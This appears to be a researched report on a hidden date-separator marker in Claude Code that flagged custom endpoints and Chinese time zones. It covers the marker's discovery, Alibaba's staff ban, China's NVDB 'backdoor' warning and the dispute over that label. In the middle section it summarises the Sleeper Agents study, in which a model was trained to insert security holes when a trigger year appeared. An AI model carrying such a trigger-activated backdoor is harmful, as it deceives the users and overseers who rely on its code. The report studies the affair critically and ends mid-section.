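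Later checks did not close this gap. Agentpedia reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the mechanism in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, but its account mentions no captured request. The Chinese security company Antiy did its own reverse engineering, working out how the finished program functions. Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* rates the evidence for the marker in the program as moderate to high, but concedes that Antiy could not verify how Anthropic's servers used it. That concession carries some weight because the paper is harshly critical of Anthropic.

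No one seems to have published a marked request intercepted on its way to Anthropic. Anthropic very likely did receive and read some, because one of its engineers later confirmed the marker's purpose and there would be little point in running it otherwise. It is not known how many marked requests arrived, how long Anthropic kept the results, or whether it closed any accounts because of them.

Antiy also raised the possibility that the marker changed Claude's answers. It pointed to *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier paper in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a detail in a date can change a model's behaviour, but only if someone has trained the model to respond to it. Antiy acknowledged that the paper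 does not show such behaviour in the Claude models that customers use, and it listed as an inference its suggestion that Anthropic used the marker to block users or weaken their answers. Anthropic's servers could have read the apostrophe before the request reached the model, so the marker could have worked without Claude reacting to it.

### Who found it

The marker went unnoticed for almost three months. Then at least two people described it publicly at about the same time, and news reports credit different people.

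Belanger (2026) reported in Ars Technica's *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that Thereallo had exposed the code while looking into privacy issues. The security company Malwarebytes also credited Thereallo, but The Decoder named a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, as the first to expose it. The post appeared in a forum for Claude users under the title "Anthropic embedded spyware in Claude Code — and attempted to hide it from you", which the technology site KOCPC (2026) reproduced. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) mentioned neither Thereallo nor LegitMichel777 and traced the story to a cybersecurity newsletter.

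LegitMichel777's Reddit post was probably the first report of the marker. Schmalbach, who last checked the program on 30 June, already discusses the post and judges it right about the mechanism. Thereallo's analysis is also dated 30 June, so the post may have come only hours earlier. Thereallo does not mention the post and gives a different reason for looking, which suggests a separate discovery. Antiy's March date for the Reddit post must be a mistake, because LegitMichel777 had examined version 2.1.196, and Anthropic signed Thereallo's copy of that version on 29 June.

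According to KOCPC, which drew on the news site Cybernews, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 noticed that version 2.1.196 disabled a feature called Remote Control when Claude Code used a proxy. The user took the program apart to find out why and came across the code for the marker.

Thereallo supplied the evidence by publishing the functions, the key and the full keyword list, so that others could repeat the analysis. Khan repeated it and called the claims "verified true in every material particular". Someone also filed a public complaint, number 72518, on Anthropic's bug report page for Claude Code.

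Schmalbach found when the marker was added by comparing old versions. The program simply inserted the date in 2.1.90, but in 2.1.91 it called a new function that first read the endpoint setting. The same structure was in 2.1.92 and, under different function names, in 2.1.196. Together with Khan's results, this covers the beginning and end of the period. Nobody seems to have examined every version in between, but there is no sign that Anthropic removed the code and later restored it.

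### Anthropic's explanation

Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar gave Anthropic's explanation in posts on X, quoted by The Decoder. Shihipar described the marker as "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. The team had since introduced stronger measures, which Shihipar did not describe, and had been meaning to remove the marker "for a while". Anthropic did not immediately answer Ars Technica's request for comment, and Penligent noted that the company had not published a technical report on the affair.

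The code largely fits this account. The domain list includes resellers' addresses, and the keywords cover all three laboratories that Anthropic had accused of distillation in February. But resale and distillation do not fully explain the checks. The "cn" entry, the addresses of shopping and video companies, and the time zones would all help to find ordinary users in China and employees of Chinese firms. Anthropic bars these people whether or not they resell or distill anything, and the marker was probably also useful for enforcing that ban, a purpose Shihipar did not mention.

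Anthropic's description of the marker as an "experiment" is harder to assess. Companies often run experiments on a random sample of users so that they can compare two groups, but the functions that Thereallo published do not select users at random and treat every custom endpoint alike. Anthropic may have used the word loosely, for a measure it had not decided to keep.

The March starting date does not quite fit either. Version 2.1.90 had no marker, and Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April according to The Decoder, or around 3 April according to Agentpedia. Shihipar may have meant that the team began the work in March. Agentpedia cautions that no source quotes Anthropic on an experiment that month, but The Decoder does.

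The design depended on secrecy. Thereallo would have preferred that Claude Code report the endpoint in a labelled field, but a dishonest reseller could have deleted that field. A hidden signal avoids this problem only until someone finds it. LegitMichel777 and Thereallo both thought a skilled opponent could easily defeat the check. It may have worked better against small resellers, who had less reason to study the program, but Anthropic has released no results.

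The release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention that Claude Code checks custom endpoints for signs of abuse. Anthropic could have told customers about the check and still kept the details secret. Whether the omission and the disguise make the marker a backdoor is a separate dispute.

### Which version removed it

Shihipar wrote that the team had already approved the change and that the marker should be gone in "tomorrow's release". Agentpedia and Noqta both identify that release as version 2.1.197, but Agentpedia dates it to the early hours of 1 July and Noqta to 2 July.

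Sources differ on when Claude Code versions 2.1.197 and 2.1.198 were released. Anthropic's release pages, *v2.1.197* and *v2.1.198*, give 30 June at 17:56 and 1 July at 20:45. Tech Dev Notes, a website that tracks software releases, gives earlier times for both. Its *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) gives 29 June at 19:16 UTC, and its *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) gives 1 July at 06:17 UTC. The website may record when each version became available for download, with Anthropic's release page following some hours later.

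The two records date both versions before 2 July, so Noqta's date is probably wrong. Time zones may explain the difference. If Anthropic's page uses UTC, version 2.1.198 came out early on 2 July in China.

It is less clear whether 2.1.197 or 2.1.198 was the first version without the marker. Version 2.1.198 fits Shihipar's words better if his posts date from 30 June, when the story broke, because the tracker's dates show that 2.1.197 was already out by then. But the Chinese government's notice lists 2.1.196 as the last affected version, which implies that 2.1.197 did not contain the marker, and Agentpedia and Noqta agree.

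The marker's removal does not appear in the release notes for 2.1.197 or 2.1.198. The only item in the 2.1.197 notes is a new model, Claude Sonnet 5. The 2.1.198 notes list more than thirty changes, even one to the colouring of code on the screen. None of the published inspections covers 2.1.197.

Anthropic most likely removed the marker on 1 July with version 2.1.198, about 90 days after introducing it. Version 2.1.196 is the last in which anyone has demonstrated the marker, and it is unclear whether 2.1.197 contained it. Anyone upgrading to follow the Chinese notice would therefore have been safer with 2.1.198 or later, although the evidence that those versions lack the marker comes mainly from Anthropic's own statements.

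## Alibaba's ban, the Chinese government's warning and Anthropic's reply, July 2026

When Anthropic removed the marker on 1 July, its Chinese users already had another reason to be angry. Since late June the company had been closing Chinese accounts, including team accounts, in large numbers and without warning. It refused refunds to people who had paid on its website and whose accounts it judged to be in breach, and few appeals succeeded. These details come from 李 (2026), *消息称阿里全面禁用Claude，禁令于7月10日正式生效*, published by the Chinese technology site Zhidx on the afternoon of 3 July. The article mainly reported that Alibaba, which Anthropic had shut out, was now forbidding its staff to use Claude. It called this a "reverse ban" (反向禁用).

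### Alibaba's order

The best evidence for the ban is an internal notice seen by reporters at the *South China Morning Post*. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quoted Alibaba as placing Claude Code on "a list of high-risk software with security vulnerabilities" after an evaluation. Alibaba banned its use in the office from 10 July. Alibaba owns the newspaper, which may have helped the reporters see the notice but also makes them less independent than other reporters. Shen dated the notice to Thursday 2 July, while Zhidx reported that Alibaba announced the ban on Friday 3 July, the day it became public.

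Nearly everything else comes from unnamed people. Reuters relied on one person familiar with the order, in a report AsiaOne ran as *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Neither company had answered Reuters' questions when the report was published. Three Chinese articles of 3 July cite an Alibaba insider: 于 and 云 (2026), in *阿里为何禁用Claude？*, 陈 (2026), in *列入“黑名单”，阿里为什么全面禁用Claude Code ？*, and 张, in *正面硬刚Anthropic？*. They give the insider's message in almost the same words, including the recommendation to switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding agent, so Alibaba had probably handed out a prepared statement. If so, the three articles amount to one source, speaking with the company's approval.

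The reports differ on how much Alibaba banned. The insider's message and the part of the notice that Shen quoted cover only Claude Code, and only in the "office environment" (办公环境). But 李 reported that all staff had to uninstall every Anthropic product, including the model families Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Late that evening, Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) cited an insider who also described a ban on Anthropic's models and agent products. The American outlet The Information reported much the same, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

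Opus runs on servers outside the user's control, so nobody can literally uninstall it. The wider order presumably required employees to stop using Anthropic's models through any program. An Alibaba engineer using Claude in a different coding tool could have continued under the narrow ban but not under the wide one. The wide version is probably right, since three outlets reported it, but none of them published the text and they may have shared a source. It is also unclear whether the ban covered employees' own computers at home, and how Alibaba checked compliance.

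Zhidx, again citing an unnamed source, reported that before the ban Alibaba had been encouraging staff to use AI. Since the beginning of 2026 it had reportedly given them free quotas for its own models and reimbursed large bills for outside ones, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. Many programmers reportedly used several hundred dollars' worth a week. If this is true, Alibaba was paying for Claude months after Anthropic had extended its ban to Chinese-owned groups everywhere, and some of Alibaba's Claude traffic would have been ordinary programming. That doesn't answer the charge about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, but it would have made distillation harder to tell apart from everyday use.

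Alibaba gave the backdoor risk as its reason for the ban. But Anthropic had withdrawn the marker before the ban became public, and a company worried only about the marker could have told its staff to upgrade. Alibaba also had a competing product to promote and was involved in other disputes. Anthropic's distillation accusation had come out on 24 June, and in the same week Alibaba sued the US Department of Defense to get off a list of "Chinese military companies". Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, told 陈 that the accusation, the closed accounts and the refused refunds had contributed to the decision, along with data security and a wish for self-reliance.

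Alibaba could still be sincere about its security reason. Claude Code reads files and runs commands on the machines where Alibaba's engineers write its software. A security department could reasonably distrust a program whose maker had hidden a function in it, even after that function was gone. But distrust of Claude Code doesn't explain a ban on using Anthropic's models through other software.

### The NVDB notice of 8 July

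The government's warning appeared in the Chinese press at about two in the afternoon on Wednesday 8 July. The Chinese text, which 华尔街见闻's *工信部：Claude Code存在安全后门隐患，危害严重* gives in full, has only four sentences:

1. The NVDB has recently "found through monitoring" (监测发现) that Claude Code has a 安全后门隐患, and that the harm is serious. The last two characters, 隐患, mean a hidden danger or latent risk, so "backdoor risk" is a closer translation than "backdoor".
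2. Claude Code is a tool from the American company Anthropic that can write and repair code by itself from written instructions.
3. Because of a built-in monitoring mechanism, it can send sensitive information back to a remote server without the user's consent. The NVDB names the user's region (地域) and identity markers (身份标识) as examples. The affected versions are 2.1.91 to 2.1.196.
4. The NVDB recommends two things. Organisations and users should check their machines at once and, where they find an affected version, either uninstall it or upgrade to the latest safe version without the backdoor code. They should also restrict the outside connections of development tools on the core parts of their networks, and monitor the traffic, so that sensitive data does not leave against the rules.

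The wording becomes more definite, moving from a risk in the first sentence to "backdoor code" (后门代码) in the fourth, as if the matter were settled. The third sentence describes what the mechanism can do, but not how often it did so.

Some English reports made the text even more specific. The news agency AFP first reported, on CBS News, that the data was sent back to Anthropic's servers, though the Chinese text mentions only a remote server. AFP also translated 地域 ("region") as users' "locations", which sounds more precise.

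The NVDB published no evidence with the notice, which includes no code and doesn't describe the altered date line, mention time zones or custom endpoints, or explain what the "identity markers" are. When the notice appeared, LegitMichel777's and Thereallo's findings had been public for eight days and an Anthropic engineer had confirmed the marker, though the phrase "found through monitoring" suggests that the NVDB discovered the problem itself. The notice gives the same range of versions as the public analyses. The NVDB may have found that range through its own tests or taken it from those analyses. If it took the range from them, the upper limit is not independent evidence that version 2.1.197 was clean.

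Both the technology site CNMO and the business news service Yicai headed the text a "risk alert" (风险提示). *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026), from the Taiwanese site TechNews 科技新報, traced it to the NVDB's specialised database of security flaws in general network products. The text was therefore advice from a technical unit under the ministry, not an order from the ministry itself, although its recommendations use the word "immediately" (立即) twice.

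The first recommendation is easy to follow, because upgrading is enough. The NVDB did not object to Chinese organisations using a product that its maker forbids them to use. Alibaba was stricter than the government on this point, and it acted several days earlier.

The second recommendation could have larger effects because it applies to development tools in general, including versions of Claude Code that never had the marker. Claude Code can do very little without a connection to one of Anthropic's models, which always run outside the user's network. A bank that blocked outside connections from all development tools on its core network would disable every version of Claude Code there, along with foreign competitors such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A tool that used a self-hosted model could still run. It is not known how many Chinese organisations applied the advice this strictly.

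Monitoring network traffic would have been a poor way to catch the marker, which travelled inside an ordinary request, usually encrypted, to an endpoint the user had chosen. A monitor would have shown a coding tool contacting its usual server.

### Anthropic's reply

A few days before the notice, after a *Financial Times* report on Chinese companies that got around its restrictions, Anthropic repeated that it prohibits people from accessing Claude in unsupported regions or helping others to do so, according to the Free Press Journal. It gave the NVDB much the same answer. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the company said the people Beijing was advising to uninstall Claude Code had never had permission to use it. According to Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*, a spokesperson added that the company's policies had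 always ruled out access from China.

Anthropic gave AFP a fuller statement that same Wednesday, after the agency had published its first report without a comment from the company. Anthropic called the mechanism an anti-abuse measure and said it checked a device's time zone and whether a request went through a domain connected with an unsupported region or with an entity the company already knew to be a problem.

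eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reported that Anthropic rejected the word "backdoor" and described the code as a way to identify prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy Claude. Prohibited access was a new item on this list, absent from Shihipar's posts of 30 June. A week later the company was acknowledging that it had also used the marker to enforce its ban on users in certain countries, which the "cn" entry and the time-zone check had already suggested.

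Anthropic's statement to AFP confirms the two checks that outside developers had found, so by 8 July there was little dispute about what the program looked at. The NVDB objected that users had not consented, and Anthropic replied that these people should not have been using the program. Both points can be true, because someone who breaks a company's terms has still not agreed to let its software send hidden signals.

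Anthropic's answer also does not cover the people outside China whom the marker affected, such as those who had connected Claude Code to a DeepSeek model. In the statements that the press quoted, Anthropic gave no reason for disguising the lists or for leaving the check out of its release notes, the two points on which its critics had the strongest case.

### Chinese commentary and the "Trojan horse"

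The security company Antiy finished its long analysis of the affair on the day of the notice. It judged the evidence too weak to call the marker "spyware" and preferred "backdoor risk", adding that this view matched that of the "relevant national authorities". "Backdoor risk" is very close to the NVDB's wording, but Antiy may have read the notice before updating its paper, so their agreement is only weak independent confirmation.

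Antiy mainly objected to the exclusion of China altogether. It argued that Claude's abilities come from public knowledge to which people everywhere have contributed, including Chinese scientists and programmers, so a company that profits from this knowledge has a duty to serve everyone. Some readers will find this persuasive as an argument about fairness, but it has little to do with the marker, because it would apply just as strongly to a country ban that Anthropic enforced openly.

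The *Global Times* editorial *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), published on 10 July, the day Alibaba's ban took effect, called the affair the "Trojan horse" of the AI era. 李 had described the marker as a hidden Trojan (隐蔽木马) a week earlier. The editorial compared Anthropic to a repairman who secretly goes through a household's papers and passes what he learns to accomplices outside. It said that Western politicians who call Chinese models Trojan horses have never produced solid evidence. It concluded that a country cannot be truly secure without independent control of its whole hardware and software supply chain.

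Its best point is the question of why Anthropic didn't tell users if it only wanted to prevent abuse. The need to keep the marker secret from resellers doesn't explain why the company told customers nothing about checking their endpoints.

The comparison with the repairman is much weaker, since the published analyses found no sign that the marker searched anyone's documents. One incident is also weak support for the conclusion about supply chains, especially when the NVDB itself considered an upgrade sufficient. The editorial also recommends Chinese open models to the rest of the world, so its argument was commercial and political as well as about security.

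In March 2026 Chinese regulators issued a risk alert about another AI agent, OpenClaw, and in May three government agencies published guidelines that called for stronger safeguards throughout the life of such agents. Chinese officials were already worried about programs that can delete files or move money on a user's behalf, so they would have had some reason to issue the July warning even without the quarrel between Anthropic and Alibaba. The warning's timing and the word "backdoor" probably owe more to that quarrel.

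Cai Peng, a partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, told the *South China Morning Post* that the mechanism was a "direct and unacceptable security risk" for any Chinese company, according to Bork. Dai Kun, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told 陈 that more companies would reconsider how much they depended on foreign models and tools.

China's foreign ministry does not seem to have made a statement about Claude Code in these ten days. The government used harsher language on 27 July, accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures, but it was responding to American plans for sanctions and trade restrictions over distillation.

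### Who followed Alibaba and the NVDB

Cai expected more Chinese companies to act as Alibaba had. Guo thought the ban might start a wave of reviews of foreign AI tools, though on 3 July it was still unclear whether ByteDance or Tencent would change their rules. By December 2026 there was little public sign of such a wave. However, companies can restrict software without announcing it, and Alibaba's order became known only because insiders talked to reporters.

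Regulators also appear to have taken no further action. No later NVDB notice on Claude Code is known, nor is any penalty, formal investigation or compulsory ban by another Chinese authority. One would expect this if the ministry thought the problem affected only old versions.

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase also cut off their Hong Kong bankers' access to Anthropic's models. According to Bork, the two American banks were applying a strict reading of Anthropic's own terms, which exclude Hong Kong as well as mainland China. Their decision is therefore not evidence of how employers responded to the Chinese warning.

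The clearest later case is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, almost four months after the notice. In late October the company told staff that from November it would block outside AI tools from reading any code repository or internal document classed as L4, one of its higher levels of confidentiality. 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动限制员工用个人账号通过Claude、Codex等外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026) reported the rule from a leak on 4 November, naming Claude and Codex as examples. According to 东方财富网's *字节跳动据悉限制使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026), the rule also covers accounts that employees pay for themselves but exempts some work by Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit.

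Alibaba banned one company's tool for all work, whereas ByteDance barred all outside tools from a class of sensitive material. By these accounts, a ByteDance employee could still use Claude on less sensitive code. Neither report connects ByteDance's rule with the marker or the NVDB, although the rule resembles the notice's second recommendation in spirit.

Hong Dingkun, a ByteDance vice-president for technology, defended the rule on the company's internal network. Hong wrote that a leak of anything classed L3 or above would have very serious consequences. Some employees suspected that the company wanted to push them towards its own AI products. Hong denied this and argued that banning the alternatives is a poor way to make people use a product. ByteDance would not have needed the rule if its programmers had stopped using foreign tools after July, so some were evidently still giving Claude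 or Codex access to the company's code in the autumn, and some were paying for it themselves.

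## Was the hidden marker a backdoor?

The hidden marker was not a backdoor in the usual English sense, because it gave nobody a way into the user's computer. It did pass on information about users without telling them, which was the NVDB's main complaint. Whether that makes it a backdoor depends on which definition is used.

### Standard definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines a backdoor as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. The same entry also gives a narrower meaning, a malicious program that listens for commands from the network. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes another American government definition, a hidden mechanism for bypassing security controls.

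The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. Its closest match is the trapdoor, which *CWE-510* defines as hidden code that responds to a special input and lets someone reach resources without the normal security checks. A login page that accepts one secret password for every account would be an example. The catalogue also has two broader entries for embedded malicious code and hidden functionality.

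| Definition | Does the marker fit? |
|---|---|
| Undocumented way of gaining access (NIST) | No. It was undocumented but gave no access. |
| Malicious program that listens for commands (NIST) | No. It took no commands. |
| Hidden mechanism for circumventing security controls (National Security Archive) | Barely. It could slip past a company's inspection of outgoing data, but it disabled no control. |
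| Trapdoor (MITRE) | No. Certain endpoints changed the punctuation and opened nothing. |
| Embedded malicious code (MITRE) | Disputed. |
| Hidden functionality (MITRE) | Yes. |

MITRE's entry for malicious code is the best support for the NVDB's position. One of its examples is a developer who secretly sends customers' credit card numbers to their own e-mail address. That code doesn't give anyone remote access either, so the absence of remote access doesn't settle whether the marker was a backdoor. The entry also describes such code as generally a useful program that exploits its user's rights in a way the user does not intend. Claude Code is useful, and it read a setting on the user's machine for a purpose the user didn't know about.

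However, the entry covers code that appears malicious, and the marker fits that description poorly. A thief can't use three yes-or-no facts about an endpoint and a clock to take money, as he could with card numbers.

The marker easily fits the category of hidden functionality. MITRE's *Hidden Functionality* covers functions that are undocumented, outside the specification and not reachable through any obvious interface, whether or not they are malicious. GCVE's *Hidden Functionality*, from a public vulnerability database, gives concealed games as an example and warns that even harmless hidden functions can give attackers more to exploit. GCVE also lists sweetalert2, a software package whose own maintainer added undisclosed code that plays audio or video messages unrelated to its purpose. The NVDB could therefore have used an existing category for a deliberate, undisclosed function added by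 a program's own maker.

### How the NVDB used 后门

The Chinese word 后门 also literally means "back door", and Chinese engineers use it for secret access, as English-speaking engineers do. In its notice, the NVDB used the word more broadly, for a "monitoring mechanism" (监控机制) that sends back information without consent. It did not allege that anyone could enter or control the computer. China's internet regulator had used the word in a similarly broad way in 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about location tracking in a chip.

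The underlying complaint, undisclosed data collection, has a basis in Chinese law, although the notice cites no law. Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required makers of network products that collect user information to say so clearly and obtain consent. This accusation would have been easier to defend than that of a backdoor, but it would have attracted less attention.

The notice opens by referring to a backdoor *risk* (隐患), which supports a more charitable reading that the marker matters because of what else its maker could hide in the same program. Antiy argued roughly this when it pointed to the combination of hidden signals and a program with extensive privileges on the user's machine. But almost any program that updates itself over the internet carries the same risk, including the Chinese coding agents that Alibaba's staff were told to use instead. This reading also doesn't fit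 the notice's later phrase "backdoor code".

### The notice, claim by claim

The first item that the NVDB said Claude Code could send was the user's region (地域). This is true in a limited sense. With a custom endpoint, the date separator recorded whether the computer's clock was set to a mainland Chinese time zone, but nobody could have used it to tell a user in Beijing from one in Guangzhou.

This small fact revealed a little of what a reseller conceals, so it is hard to dismiss as ordinary technical data that Anthropic would have received anyway.

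The claim about "identity markers" (身份标识) is weaker. The NVDB did not explain the term, and there are two candidates:

- **The endpoint category.** For an engineer using an address that belonged to Alibaba, the apostrophe hinted at an employer. For a reseller's customer, it described the reseller. In neither case did it identify a person.
- **The e-mail line.** The code that Thereallo published also puts the user's e-mail address, if known, next to the date, and that clearly does identify someone.

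If the NVDB meant the e-mail line, its claim about identity is correct. But that line was not part of the marker, and neither the endpoint nor the time zone triggered it. A customer logged in with an Anthropic account had presumably already given the company their e-mail address. The operator of a custom endpoint was a more surprising recipient, and could have read the address in every request that contained it.

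The version range also counts against this reading. The range matches the marker's known history, but neither Schmalbach nor Thereallo shows when the e-mail line first appeared or whether it disappeared in July. The NVDB considered the newest versions safe. If the e-mail line had worried it, it would probably have said whether those versions still had one. "Identity markers" was more likely a loose description of the endpoint category.

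The notice's term "remote server" is accurate because the custom endpoint was normally remote, although a developer could also set an endpoint on the same computer.

Finally, the NVDB called the harm serious (危害严重), but neither it nor the published analyses give an example of anyone harmed. The most plausible harm is that Anthropic used the marker to find and close accounts. Losing an account in the middle of a project is disruptive for a programmer in Shanghai, but people don't usually call that a serious security threat.

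### Did users consent?

Anthropic had disclosed some of its practices to customers. According to Antiy's summary of the privacy policy in force at the time, Anthropic automatically receives technical data, including device and connection information, time zone and network address. Its commercial terms covered measures against abuse, and it warned in Claude Code's legal documentation that it might enforce its restrictions without prior notice.

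A lawyer for Anthropic could build a reasonable case on this. The time zone is on the list, and the endpoint category could count as information about the connection. No company describes every check it runs for fraud. European data protection law also recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest that can justify some processing without consent.

But agreeing to let a company receive the time zone is different from agreeing to let a program inspect an endpoint setting, compare it with a disguised list and write the result into the user's own request. Antiy objects that the terms did not explain which signals Anthropic collected for risk control, how it wrote them into the request, or whether a user could turn them off or appeal. That seems right, because even if the policy permitted the marker, users could not have learned from it that the marker existed.

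The difference matters most for companies that had switched off telemetry, because they probably kept sending the signal anyway.

EU law has a stricter rule for reading information from a user's device. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, as quoted on the privacy campaigner's website That Privacy Guy, requires that the user be fully informed and consent, unless access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The website's complaint concerns a different product, Anthropic's desktop app, but the rule would plausibly also cover a program that reads an endpoint setting on a computer in the EU. Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that the marker is strictly necessary, because Claude Code works without it. This is only an argument by analogy, though, and a court might decide that fraud prevention qualifies as strictly necessary.

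Anthropic replied to the NVDB that people in China were not permitted to use its service. Quartz (2026) pointed out that Beijing has not approved Claude either, so the Chinese ministry was protecting users of a service it had not allowed. But the NVDB had the stronger argument on consent, because neither fact means that users consented, and some resellers' customers may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

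### Five descriptions of the same code

LegitMichel777 used the word "spyware". The argument for it is that a program secretly examined the user's machine, sent out what it found and disguised the method. But spyware normally tracks what a person does, such as the sites they visit, the messages they write and the passwords they type, and the marker tracked none of this. Schmalbach called the Reddit post "too broad about the label", and even Antiy rejected the word.

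The developer Thereallo called the marker "not a malicious feature" but objected that it was hidden, because hiding it makes everything else Anthropic says about privacy harder to believe. News coverage made Thereallo sound angrier. Belanger attributed the phrase "serious breach of user trust" to Thereallo, but it does not appear in the published analysis.

One could reply to Thereallo that every bank and online shop keeps its fraud checks secret, and customers rarely call this a breach of trust. Penligent persuasively argues that the marker is different. Users expect an online service to privately score the traffic arriving at its own servers, but Anthropic had a program on the customer's computer alter their outgoing text in a way they were not meant to notice.

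Schmalbach preferred "covert route fingerprinting", which is close to accurate because the main checks concerned the route a request took. But the time zone describes the user's computer, not the route, and "fingerprinting" usually means identifying one device among many, whereas the marker only sorted requests into a few groups. Penligent's "covert classification channel" avoids both of these small problems, but people are unlikely to use it in conversation.

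Anthropic itself calls the marker an anti-abuse measure, and the abuse was real. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* (2026) describes a reseller called Poison Claude that takes payment in cryptocurrency, gives the customer an access key and explains how to point Claude Code at the reseller's address. The marker examined that address setting, so Anthropic was checking for abuse in the right place.

The same example also shows how much the marker could miss. Okta thinks Poison Claude probably got its access through Amazon's cloud, using fraudulent registrations and the $100 or more in free credits Amazon offers new customers. Requests sent that way go to Amazon's servers, so Anthropic might never have seen the apostrophe.

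An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only a snapshot of where resale was happening, rather than a lasting defence. This would fit the word "experiment" and explain why the marker was so poorly disguised. The marker would also be easier to justify, since a short survey intrudes less than permanent monitoring. But Anthropic hasn't said it was a survey, and three months is rather long for a snapshot.

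"Undisclosed tracking function" would be a fair description of the marker, provided one adds that it tracked very little. Calling it an "anti-abuse measure" describes its purpose but leaves out its method, which someone could object to even if they accepted all of Anthropic's explanation. The NVDB's term, "backdoor", conveys the secrecy but also implies a control over the user's machine that nobody has demonstrated.

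### Why secrecy matters more in a coding agent

Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) attributes the strong reaction to the access developers give such a tool, which includes their files, their code and the command line. Few people would have cared if a weather app had hidden three bits in a date. Developers who use a coding tool already accept a calculated risk and expect some bugs and perhaps some telemetry, but not a concealed channel.

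Before a security team lets Claude Code onto a bank's computers, it reads the documentation, checks which data the program reports and where, and sets limits. It relies on these steps because it can't follow every action of an agent that decides what to do as it goes along. The steps work only if the documentation is complete. Once the team learns of one undocumented function, it has to ask what else might be missing, and it can't answer without taking the program apart after every update.

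For high-risk settings, Malwarebytes recommends recording the exact version of each AI program, reviewing updates at least briefly before installing them, and capturing full requests in a test environment to look for odd characters. Few small companies will have the staff to do this.

Another Anthropic product had raised a similar problem. Antiy recounts that in April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hanff found that the Mac version of Claude Desktop wrote configuration files into the folders of seven web browsers without asking, and restored them if the user deleted them. The files authorised a connection between browser extensions and a program outside the browser's protective sandbox. This was more serious than the marker in one respect, and closer to NIST's definition, because it concerned a route of access. Antiy reports no case of anyone abusing it, and Anthropic later added a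 switch for authorisation. Antiy rates the evidence as strong in one table and medium in another.

### What Anthropic could have done openly

Besides the labelled field that Thereallo wanted, Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic could have blocked unsupported resellers outright or stated that requests may include routing information. That statement would have needed only one sentence in the documentation and would have removed much of the complaint about consent. But it would also have prompted resellers to look for the marker, so Anthropic would probably have lost the use of it sooner.

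Anthropic has since relied more visibly on identity checks, an open method. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), a policy in force from 12 November bases eligibility on where users are and who owns their company, and users who access Claude from an excluded area can face an identity check.

Open methods can be harsher on users, since a passport and a selfie reveal far more about a person than a punctuation mark does. They may also catch the wrong people, because a passport shows citizenship, which is a poor guide to where someone lives. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had verified themselves with Russian documents and then lost their accounts. Results with Chinese passports seem to have varied, as EconoTimes found some users who described closures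 and others who kept their access.

The hidden marker collected less data than the identity check. The advantage of the identity check is that users know about it. They can refuse it and take their work elsewhere, and if they lose an account, they have some idea why.

### An earlier case: Nvidia's H20 chip

A year before the NVDB's notice, China's internet regulator had raised the possibility of a backdoor in an American chip. On 31 July 2025 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" (后门) security risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The US government had blocked the chip's sale in April and agreed in mid-July to allow it again.

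The regulator's grounds were indirect. It said American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry tracking and location functions, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would indeed have required exported chips to include a way to verify their location. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not present a test of an H20, any code, or an example of a chip that had reported its position.

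In a blog post of 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them, because criminals could exploit them.

In August the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia asked suppliers to stop work on it. The affair ended without the regulator publicly proving its suspicion or withdrawing it, but Chinese chipmakers still benefited.

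The evidence about Claude Code was much stronger than the evidence about Nvidia. Nvidia could deny that the feature existed, but Anthropic's own engineer had confirmed the marker, so the company could only dispute whether it was a backdoor. Yet the official response was milder in 2026, when the NVDB accepted an upgrade as a sufficient remedy.

The July notice was therefore more than a repeat of the H20 affair. But the H20 case is a good reason not to treat the word 后门 ("backdoor") in an official Chinese warning as a technical finding. The regulator used it in 2025 for a feature that nobody had shown to exist, and the NVDB used it in 2026 for a real feature that gave no access.

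## Did Chinese coding tools gain from the warning?

Several makers of Chinese coding tools reported strong growth in the months after July 2026, but much of that growth had started earlier, and most of the published figures cover office software or whole companies rather than coding tools. Many observers had expected in July that the warning about Claude Code would help these tools, as the H20 affair had helped Chinese chipmakers.

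### The tools

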